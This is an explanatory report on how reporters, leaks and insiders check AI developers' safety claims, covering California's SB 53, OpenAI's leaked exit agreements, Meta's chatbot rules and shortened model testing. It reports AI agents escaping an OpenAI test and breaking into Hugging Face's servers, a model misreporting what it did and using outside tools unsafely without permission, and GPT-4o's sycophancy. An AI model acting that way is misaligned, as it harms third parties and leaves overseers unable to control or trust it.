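# Journalism, leaks and insider accounts as checks on AI developers' safety claims

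## Safety claims by AI developers and the ways outsiders can check them

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. These companies make many public statements about how much they will spend on safety, how they test models before release, which documents they will publish, what safety rules they follow and, sometimes, what has gone wrong. A safety claim is any such statement that could in principle turn out to be false. For example, "Outside experts tested this model before we released it" is a safety claim, but "Safety is our priority" is too vague to count.

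Auditors check a listed company's accounts every year, and aviation inspectors can enter aircraft factories. Frontier AI has had nothing comparable for most of its short history. The public has therefore learned about shortfalls, where a developer does less than it claimed, mainly through informal checks, meaning exposure by reporters, leaks, insiders or outside researchers who have no legal right of access to the company. Some other shortfalls have come out through lawsuits.

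### Four types of claim

Safety claims fall into four types, and they differ a good deal in how much an outsider can see.

Pledges of resources are the hardest to check because developers do not publish how they divide their chips among teams. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new research team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, for four years of work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Only the employees who requested computing time and those who granted or refused it know whether the team got its share.

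Descriptions of process are a little easier to check. In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would have their models tested internally and externally before release. An outsider can see the release date and whatever the company chose to publish about the tests. Only staff and contracted testers know how many days the testers had, whether they worked on the final version of the model, and whether anyone acted on the findings. Contracted testers have often signed confidentiality agreements.

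Promised documents are far more visible. According to a summary by the innovation-policy organisation SSTI, the White House commitments included a public report with every significant new model. Anyone can check online whether such a report exists and whether it came out with the model or later, but these checks don't show whether the report is accurate or complete.

Incident disclosure differs from other types of safety claim because developers often make the claim by saying nothing. Outsiders can't tell from silence alone whether a developer had no incidents or didn't report them. Whether they can find out depends a lot on where the damage occurs. The San Francisco news site Mission Local recounts that in the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks without supervision) escaped an internal OpenAI test and broke into the servers of an outside company, Hugging Face. Hugging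 Face could notice the break-in, whereas no outsider would witness an agent tampering with records inside the developer's own network.

### System cards, safety frameworks and evaluations

Developers publish a system card or model card with a model to describe its capabilities, tests and safeguards. A safety framework is more general. It is the developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for, such as help with making biological weapons, and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's the Responsible Scaling Policy. A pre-release evaluation tests what a model can do, or is inclined to do, before customers get it. The testers might give the model a set of hacking tasks and count how many it completes, sometimes with the safeguards switched off so that refusals do not hide an ability.

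The framework sets a threshold, and the evaluation measures whether the model has reached it. The framework then determines which safeguards must be in place at release, and the system card reports all this to the public. Readers can catch some shortfalls without inside help by comparing the system card with the framework, but the developer wrote both documents and ran or commissioned most of the tests.

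### Which claims the law now covers

As of December 2026, the law covers documents fairly well and incidents narrowly. It covers testing only to the extent that the developer has put its own rules in writing, and it hardly covers resources at all.

The older promises remain voluntary, and no agency can enforce them. When the White House announced its deal in 2023, PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that some commitments called for third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below thresholds they had set.

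California turned part of this into law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) set out. Its heaviest duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Under the act, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, such a company must:

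- publish a safety framework and comply with it;
- publish a transparency report no later than the release of each new frontier model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators took part (a system card will do);
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or about its compliance with its own framework;
- report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it.

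Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

Most of these requirements have limits. The ban on false statements does not cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, though they must describe the reason and keep the original for five years. Incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law, so the public will get only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. Only the attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company in the top tier. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

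SB 53 also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and materially raises catastrophic risk. Mission Local reported that at a hearing in August 2026, a state emergency-services official said the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold". The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

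SB 53 also sets no minimum for safety spending or testing time. It holds developers to their own written rules, which gives their lawyers a reason to word those rules loosely. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026).

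Commentators disagree about how much checking the act provides for. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes a bargain in which companies design and disclose their own practices and government bodies gain the power to verify them. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law offers no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The objection seems right based on the text of the act, which provides for no inspections or compulsory audits.

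California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in 2026, then sued the company in November. According to the lawsuit, as described in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI responded to the subpoenas with a little public information, some blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. If this allegation is true, even the legal power to demand information has so far yielded little more than reporters could find for themselves.

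New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it will require large frontier developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, file disclosures and report incidents. Like California's SB 53, it bars materially false statements. The privacy professionals' association IAPP considers the amended act close to California's law in most respects. However, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that New York gave one regulator, its Department of Financial Services, broad authority both to write rules and to enforce them. Illinois has since passed its own frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with the other two.

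The European Union has the stronger tools on paper. Its AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). The office can demand information, get access to models and order recalls. Providers can follow the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI or show in some other way that they meet the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Companies that sign the code's safety chapter send the AI Office a framework and a report on each of their most capable models, but they publish summaries only where that helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. The duty to be truthful is likewise owed mainly to the regulator, since the Act provides for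 fines on companies that give the AI Office incorrect or misleading information.

The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes mandatory independent testing and wider incident reporting, both of which would require new legislation. California's two existing audit laws create a voluntary scheme for accredited auditors and a register of them, but neither requires developers to undergo an audit (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). At the federal level, however, an executive order of December 2025 directs agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

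### How information gets out

Because so little inspection is compulsory, most evidence that AI developers have fallen short of their safety claims still reaches the public through people who had no obligation to disclose it and often faced some pressure not to.

A leak is a document or recording that reaches an outsider without the company's permission. It provides the company's own words, but an outsider may not know whether a document is a draft or was later replaced. An insider account is a statement about the company by someone who works or worked there, named or anonymous, and its reliability depends on that person's memory and honesty. A whistleblower is an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to a manager, an authority or the public, and the law protects only some of these reports. One person can do all three, as when an engineer gives a reporter a memo, explains what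 it meant and then files a complaint with a regulator. Investigative reporting means finding such material and testing it before publication.

AI developers sometimes invite outside researchers to examine them. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave access to METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to an 18-day window, although it had detected irregular activity weeks before the window opened. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had handled the problem. This is still an informal check because OpenAI set the terms.

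### How a newsroom tests a claim

Newsrooms differ, but a reporter usually begins with the exact wording of the claim, because "we test every model" and "we test every major model" take different facts to refute. The reporter then authenticates any leaked documents by checking their metadata and formatting and showing them to someone who would have received the originals. The company often confirms that a document is real while disputing what it means.

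Next the reporter looks for people with direct knowledge, such as those who ran the test, sat in the meeting or read the memo. Editors usually want at least two of them for a serious allegation. The reporter normally knows an anonymous source's name, and often an editor does too. Readers can use the published description of a source to help judge whether the source has first-hand knowledge. "Two people who took part in the testing" describes sources who do, while "people familiar with the matter" can include someone who heard the story second-hand.

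Before publication, the reporter puts the specific allegations to the company and gives it time to respond. This is partly to be fair and partly to catch errors, since the company knows things the reporter does not. The reporter can check a precise denial, such as "the testers had five weeks", but not a general statement about taking safety seriously. Readers tend to take such a statement as an admission, though it may not be one.

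Serious news outlets correct their mistakes publicly, so a story that stands uncorrected for years is more likely to be accurate. This is weak evidence for stories about AI developers, because a company may leave an error unchallenged if refuting it would mean disclosing its records.

Several sources may provide no more evidence than one if they all rely on the same person. Suppose a reader starts at even odds that a company cut its testing short, and that a source is four times as likely to report this if it is true as if it is false. One source's report moves the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. Reports from three sources move them to 64 to 1 (4 × 4 × 4), or about 98%, if each source saw the testing firsthand and their errors are unrelated. If all three heard it from the same colleague, the odds are still 4 to 1.

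Most cases lie somewhere in between. The sources may have read the same memo, belonged to the same aggrieved team or left together for the same competitor. A second news outlet that confirms the story may have called the same people. Readers can seldom tell how much the accounts depend on one another, because newspapers protect their sources by concealing who they are and how they know each other. This makes a document written before the dispute began especially valuable, because no later grievance can have influenced it.

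### Two questions for every kind of evidence

A source of evidence about a developer's safety claims can be judged by whether the shortfalls it reports are real and how many it misses. Newsroom rules help prevent false reports, but sometimes cause real shortfalls to go unreported. An editor who insists on two direct witnesses and a document will print fewer false stories, but will also drop some true ones that only a single engineer could support.

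The detection rate, or the share of AI developers' failures to meet their safety claims that becomes public, is hard to estimate because nobody has a complete list of those failures. Researchers have tried to estimate it for other kinds of corporate misconduct. The cases that surface may also differ systematically from the ones that stay hidden, a problem known as selection bias. A developer whose former staff talk to reporters can look worse than a competitor whose staff keep quiet, even if the competitor has broken more of its promises.

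## Leaked documents on OpenAI's exit agreements and Meta's chatbot rules

Former employees of an AI developer may stay quiet because they have nothing to report or because a contract forbids them to speak. Before May 2024, outsiders could not tell which was true of people who had left OpenAI, because they had promised not to criticise the company and not to reveal that promise. Leaked copies of the contracts revealed these terms over a few days that month.

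### The first Vox report and Altman's reply

In mid-May 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned. Leike at first said only "I resigned". On 17 May, the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper (2024), who had seen OpenAI's exit agreement, explained in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* why so few former employees were talking. The exit agreement included a non-disparagement agreement that barred them for life from criticising the company, even with facts that were already public. Former employees would also break it by admitting that it existed.

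OpenAI used employees' equity to enforce the promise. Like many start-ups, it paid staff largely in ownership stakes that vest, or become the employee's property, in stages over several years. Employees generally think of vested equity as pay they have already received. According to Piper, anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

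Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AI that is generally at least as capable as people). He refused to sign the exit agreement and confirmed publicly that this had meant giving up what would probably have become a huge sum. He was also freer to talk about the agreement than former colleagues who had signed it, since its secrecy clause didn't bind him.

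After the story appeared, an OpenAI spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Her sources said this was a change of policy as they understood it. When she asked whether the policy had changed, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted an apology. He repeated that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity, but acknowledged that its exit papers had contained a provision for "potential equity cancellation". He wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

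### How the contracts worked

Piper's second report, *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees*, published by Vox on 22 May, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. Vox posted the most important ones, so readers can follow the mechanism clause by clause.

OpenAI's power over staff equity came from the contract governing Aestas, LLC, part of the holding structure through which staff owned their stakes, or "units". Section 7.5(c) of OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) gave a departing member 60 days to deliver a "general release" of claims. Otherwise the company cancelled all the member's units and could demand back anything it had paid out on them since the departure. Section 7.9 let the manager, another OpenAI entity, choose who could take part in tender offers, the organised sales in which staff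 could sell units for cash. OpenAI was not listed on a stock exchange, so units were worth little in practice to a holder who could not sell them in a tender offer.

The exit letter that OpenAI (2024) sent to people who resigned repeated the 60-day condition. A release of claims is normally a promise not to sue, but the General Release that OpenAI wanted signed went much further:

- The employee agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party in a manner reasonably calculated to harm its reputation. The clause had no end date.
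- The employee agreed to keep the terms secret "now and forever", except from a lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family. If one of those people talked, the employee was liable.
- In return the employee kept the units that had already vested. OpenAI offered no new money.
- If the employee broke the agreement, OpenAI could claim damages and legal costs and take back the units.
- Disputes went mainly to private arbitration, where the public would be unlikely to hear of them.
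- The agreement was void unless the employee signed within seven days.

The release did let people give information to state and federal agencies, though they waived any money they might gain from doing so. Whistleblowers took OpenAI's agreements to the US securities regulator later that year. The release had no similar exception for talking to reporters or the public about safety. In 2024 no American agency had the job of checking a developer's safety claims, so being allowed to report to agencies was of little use to someone who doubted those claims.

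The seven-day limit also appears to have been OpenAI's own choice, since the Aestas agreement allowed 60 days. When one employee asked for another week to review the papers, a company representative insisted on the seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity". Piper reported that most people gave in. When one hired a lawyer instead, OpenAI dropped the mention of cancellation from its new papers but threatened that if he didn't sign, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". Piper pointed out that OpenAI could carry out that threat and still truthfully say it had never taken anyone's equity.

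OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell their equity at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change. Vox could not establish who had authorised the threat to take back vested equity. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer whom Piper consulted, called such a threat "egregious and unusual".

The public copy of the Aestas agreement is incomplete, with only a cover, a signature page and roughly nine pages from the middle. Those pages let the company remove a member for "Cause" and cancel the member's units, but they do not define "Cause". The emails came from people who had argued with OpenAI and kept the correspondence, and who may have been treated more harshly than colleagues who signed at once. The emails prove that OpenAI used these tactics on some people, but not how often it did so.

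### What the signatures prove

Altman signed the Aestas agreement as chief executive. It is dated 10 April 2023, thirteen months before he wrote that he had not known. Piper found that all three signatures on the last page were his, because he also signed for the manager and on behalf of the members. Gizmodo took the papers to suggest that he did know.

The documents suggest that Altman knew about the clause, but his signature is weaker evidence of this than it looks. He would have signed the agreement whether or not he had read section 7.5(c), which is on page 51, and busy executives often sign long contracts on their lawyers' word. The signature proves that he took formal responsibility for the clause, but not that he had read it or that anyone had told him how staff were using it. The clause requires only a release of claims. The ban on criticism is in the General Release, which Brad Lightcap,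 the chief operating officer, signed, according to Vox.

The documents are harder to reconcile with the account of Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. Kwon told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that "The team did catch this ~month ago". But he had signed the exit letter as general counsel, and the letter is short and states the condition in one plain sentence, so it would be hard to sign without noticing the condition. The published copy shows the year but not the day or month, so it is impossible to tell whether he signed before or after the team "caught" the problem.

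There is much less doubt that OpenAI as an organisation knew about the equity threat, even if Altman did not, as he said in his apology. Its representatives were using the threat in emails that spring, and its standard papers contained it. When Vox asked how the clauses had got into the agreement without Altman's knowledge, Kwon apologised but did not answer the question. OpenAI did not respond when Vox asked whether the signature contradicted Altman's statement.

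The accusation came up again in April 2025, when twelve former employees sought to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. One of them, Todor Markov, who had since moved to the rival developer Anthropic, declared that Altman "had directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge", as Fortune (2025) reported. According to Futurism's account of the declaration, Altman denied at a staff meeting that he had known of the clause, and Vox then published the documents. Markov's statement is useful evidence of what Altman told his staff, but it adds little independent evidence that the denial was false, because Markov seems to have relied on the same signature as everyone else. The judge refused the brief because it consisted of factual assertions that did not help with the legal questions then before the court.

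An email or meeting record showing that somebody explained the clause to Altman would be far better evidence, but Piper doesn't mention one in either of her reports.

### How complete was the release?

OpenAI quickly backed down, telling Vox on 22 May 2024 that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and releasing former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual" (binding on OpenAI too). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) confirmed the next day that the release covered "a majority" of past employees. OpenAI wrote to them that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. If OpenAI kept its word, Kokotajlo did not lose his equity.

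A week later, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, questioned how many former staff were free to criticize the company. It gave an incomplete list of former staff and estimated that more than 500 might have signed non-disparagement agreements. Only five had publicly reported being released. The list included people who had gone on to evaluate AI models or advise governments, whose silence about OpenAI would matter most. Several of them replied that they had never signed.

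Five out of 500 sounds damning, but it is a poor basis for concluding that OpenAI had failed to send the letters.

 

Most people have no particular reason to announce their release, and some thought they were not allowed to. One person who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 noticed after being released that the secrecy clause still seemed to apply, so even saying "I have been released" might break it. This person asked OpenAI's human-resources staff for permission to speak and got it.

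In some emails, OpenAI wrote that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", while in others it lifted only the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms. A former employee who had moved to METR pointed out that the original contract allowed changes only in a document signed by both sides, so it was unclear whether an email was legally binding. After publicly backing down, though, OpenAI would have found it very awkward to sue anyone for criticizing it.

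The post proposed that former employees who were free to speak should say so. The idea came from the "warrant canary", a notice on a company's website that it has never received a secret order for customer data. The company takes the notice down if it receives such an order. Each former employee who spoke up would make the others' silence a little more informative.

The same METR employee thought that non-disparagement was the smaller problem, because ordinary confidentiality agreements already cover anything a person learns inside a company. The extra clause therefore matters only for criticism based on public information. This seems right. After the retraction, OpenAI could no longer punish former employees for their opinions, but it could still restrict them from disclosing the internal facts that outsiders need to check a safety claim. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment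 to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that in October 2026 three dismissed employees said OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken about safety, and the company replied that they had mishandled sensitive information.

### Anthropic's clauses

The OpenAI story led people to ask about other developers. In the summer of 2024, a LessWrong user wrote that Anthropic had also asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that Anthropic had been removing the terms since 1 June, that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so, and that the company would not enforce it against people who raised safety concerns.

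McCandlish also wrote that Anthropic had never tied these terms to vested equity. That difference matters because severance is extra money that a company offers on departure, often to people it has dismissed, and someone who turns it down loses nothing they had already earned. But the secrecy, which is what misleads outsiders, was much the same.

McCandlish expressed regret that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could disclose them. A former employee replied that his own agreement had explicitly forbidden disclosure, though he said McCandlish might not have known. McCandlish then wrote that Anthropic was "not claiming" it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement. Readers had no contract to check, so they could not judge whether "unclear" was fair, whereas anyone could settle such a dispute about OpenAI by reading paragraph 10 of its papers.

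### Meta's rules for chatbots

On 14 August 2025, Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025) described Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a document of more than 200 pages that set out what staff and contractors should accept from the company's chatbots when building and training them. According to the text carried in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to comment on a child's attractiveness, but forbade describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. They also permitted arguments that one race is less intelligent than another, and false statements about real people if the chatbot added a disclaimer.

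Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. After Reuters sent questions, the company removed the passages that allowed flirtation and romantic role-play with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which he said prohibited sexualised role-play between adults and minors. He acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. Other passages Reuters had flagged were still in place, and Meta declined to share the new version.

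Stone's explanation is hard to accept as it stands. According to the document, Meta's legal, public-policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Written rules on what staff should accept are a policy, even if the company has other policies. The approvals have the same weakness as Altman's signature, since an approver may not have read every page of a 200-page manual. But if this was an error, several departments failed to catch it, and it stayed in place until a reporter asked about it.

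The rules do not show how often chatbots behaved this way. The document states that the standards do not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" answers, and a model can break its developer's rules or be more cautious than they require. The Wall Street Journal had already found, however, that in practice Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with teenagers. That finding alone could have reflected a failure of the safeguards. The leaked rules made it much more likely that Meta had decided to tolerate the behavior, which outside testing could not have established. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called such documents "some of the best documentation out there" of how these systems can be expected to behave, and wished that AI companies were more open about these decisions.

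Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry the day after the Reuters report and asked Meta for earlier drafts of the rules and for internal risk reports. At the end of August, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to hold romantic conversations with teenagers. In September, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions to children. Reuters had obtained only one version of the rules, and the drafts Hawley requested could show who wrote the passages on children and whether anyone at Meta had objected to them.

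## Anonymous accounts of shortened safety testing

The length of a safety test is harder to prove than the wording of a contract or rulebook, which an insider can leak in full for readers to check. The best-known reports of shortened testing, all about OpenAI, rely on what people told reporters, mostly anonymously.

### GPT-4o's week of tests

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT, on 13 May 2024. In July, the Washington Post reported that some of OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressed to rush through a new testing protocol to meet the launch date. GPT-4o was the first big test of the company's Preparedness Framework. The Post cited three people "familiar with the matter", who feared retaliation. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process." According to the story, testers squeezed the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees, and OpenAI invited staff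 to a launch party before the testing had begun.

The Post also spoke to a fourth anonymous person, a representative of the preparedness team who gave the company's side. He agreed that the evaluations were done in a single week and that the timing was "squeezed", but said a week was enough to complete them. Anticipating the problem, he and the company's leaders had agreed in April that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. His team held dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the advisory group, which reviews the risk scores, that it would have little time. Afterwards, he said, the team's view was "Let's not do it again."

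OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners" but recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had committed to giving the process more time in future.

Both sides therefore agree that testing took a week. Without the test logs, that is about as well established as it can be, because the representative had every reason to give a longer figure if he honestly could. They disagree about whether a week was enough, and the critics offered less evidence on that point. According to the Post, employees expected the model to pass but were dismayed that the company treated the tests as an afterthought. The party is weak evidence, since companies plan parties for products that may still be delayed. The fallback plan matters more because, if it was real, a bad result would have changed what OpenAI launched, but only the representative vouched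 for it.

The story also quoted a former engineer by name, William Saunders, who had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work. He had resigned in February, so he could not give a first-hand account of what happened in May.

### A higher risk score after the launch

In September 2024, OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and two other senior people resigned. The Wall Street Journal then reported, according to the AI newsletter Transformer, that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o so hastily that it discovered only after the launch that the model's persuasiveness exceeded an internal standard.

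Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) gave a fuller account in Fortune a few days later, in *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI*. They interviewed current and former employees and other people familiar with the company, who feared breaching nondisclosure clauses. One source said that the safety teams had nine days and worked more than 20 hours a day. The teams pleaded with Murati for more time, but she said the launch date could not move. OpenAI wanted to launch before Google showed its new AI features, which was due to happen on 14 May. At launch, the tests were not entirely finished or verified, though the preliminary assessment was that GPT-4o was safe. A safety researcher later found that the model might rate "high" rather than "medium" for persuasion.

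A "high" rating would have mattered because, under the rule in OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the company could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below once safeguards were in place. OpenAI told Fortune that the higher ratings came from a flaw in the later tests' method and that "medium" was correct. It added that hundreds of millions of people had since used the model safely. The number of users is weak evidence, because it can't show whether the model persuaded any of them.

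The system card came out on 8 August, almost three months after the launch. DT Next, an Indian news site, quoted its finding that the persuasiveness of the model's text "marginally crossed into medium risk", while its voice was rated low risk. GPT-4o's political arguments were no more persuasive overall than those of professional human writers, but did better in three of twelve comparisons. The official score was near the bottom of the medium band, while the researcher's was in the band above. At least one of the two measurements must have been poor, and readers can't tell which. A researcher outside OpenAI, also anonymous, told Fortune (2025) that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release, which makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible and the "medium" rating less reassuring.

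Kahn and colleagues wrote that multiple sources had independently confirmed aspects of the Journal's timeline, but in their account the nine days and the persuasion finding both seem to come from one person. They also reported a similar dispute over OpenAI's next model, o1, which was released in preview that September. A source said that Altman, partly to impress investors, had overruled staff who thought the model was not ready, and that a team was still refining it after the launch. Two members of the board's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, replied under their own names that the release had demonstrated rigorous evaluations. Being named makes them more accountable, but board members depend heavily on what management shows them.

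### The Financial Times on o3

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to assess its latest models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), Investing.com's summary of the report, says the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says testers had less than a week in some cases, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. At least one of the eight was a current tester, who thought the rush was reckless.

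The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* describes two technical complaints that the sources also made. The first was that OpenAI had promised special tests for dangerous misuse, such as help with making biological weapons, but had run them in full only on older, less capable models. The second was that it often tested "checkpoints", versions of a model saved while development continues, rather than the model it released. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said that automation had saved time and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

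The Financial Times story matters partly because Held had told the Post nine months earlier that OpenAI would allow more time for testing in future. GPT-4o's hurried testing did not in itself break the White House commitments, which required testing before release but set no minimum number of days. The model went through internal and external tests before its launch. But a commitment to allow more time is a safety claim, and if the eight sources were right about o3, OpenAI doesn't seem to have kept it. The company could answer that its automated tests did more in each day, which may be true but would not mean that it had allowed more time.

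### Why days are a poor measure

The amount of work done in a week of testing can vary widely. GPT-4o's testers reportedly rehearsed beforehand, had evaluators ready in several cities, and worked most of the night. GPT-4 came out before the Preparedness Framework existed, so its six months of testing did not cover the same list of tests as GPT-4o's one week. Testing time probably fell from months to days partly because a team that has already built a test can run it much faster on the next model.

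Automation helps most with repetitive tests, because a computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight and score the answers. It helps less where testers must build something new or wait for human experts. For example, testers may fine-tune a model, meaning train it further, on biological data to find out how far a determined attacker could push it. Somebody has to assemble the data, and specialists may have to judge the results. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini, a smaller model released in early 2025, mentioned that a fine-tuned GPT-4o could solve one biological task but gave no such results for newer models. Automation does not address that complaint, which concerns a missing test rather than the speed of testing.

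Developers have testers work on an earlier version of a model partly to give them more time. Developers keep adjusting the model until shortly before release, so testers who start sooner work on something further from what customers will get. OpenAI had disclosed in its system card for o1 that outside testers and its own preparedness team worked on a "near-final checkpoint", while other safety evaluations used the release version. It judged that the earlier results still applied. Anyone who read the card could have confirmed this part of the Financial Times story without an anonymous source, but could not have checked whether the two versions really were alike.

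The GPT-4o system card describes a much longer period of testing than the Post's story does. OpenAI wrote that more than 100 outside red teamers (people who try to make a model misbehave) tested versions of the model at different stages of training from early March to late June 2024, starting about ten weeks before the launch and continuing until about six weeks after it. The periods differ because the Post's week refers to the preparedness evaluations, while the card's almost four months refer to a broader search for problems, much of it on unfinished versions. The card's dates also confirm that OpenAI released the model before the outside testing was over, although they don't prove the Journal's separate claim about persuasion.

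Outside evaluators can report on their own part of the process. METR, which tests what AI models can do on long tasks, wrote in April 2025 that it had evaluated o3 in a short time and with only simple agent set-ups, according to All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*. An agent set-up is the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps, and a better one often improves the same model's performance. A hurried evaluation is therefore more likely to underestimate a model's abilities than to overestimate them. TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time* reports that METR also had less time with o3 than with o1.

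METR's statement is the best support for the Financial Times story. METR spoke on the record, knew firsthand how much time it had for testing, and had little reason to exaggerate because it needed OpenAI's goodwill for future access. But it could not know how long OpenAI's own staff had spent on testing. According to a separate article in The Decoder, METR also cautioned that testing a model's capabilities before release is not enough to manage the risk.

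Extra time also doesn't help if nobody is looking for the problem. In spring 2025 an OpenAI update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. ISPR's *Perils of presence* reproduces a commentary on OpenAI's account of the mistake. The company wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some expert testers had worried about a change in tone and style. According to the commentary, OpenAI overrode the experts because a wider group of ordinary users liked the update. If so, another week of the same tests would probably have made no difference.

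### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The sources on GPT-4o described a launch date that the safety teams could not move. In September 2026, however, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* in the Wall Street Journal (Zeff, 2026).

This time the Journal had a named source with direct responsibility, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said that the model had done worse than its predecessor at being honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and at asking permission before going ahead with tasks. It sometimes used outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe, she said. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the decision the same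 day.

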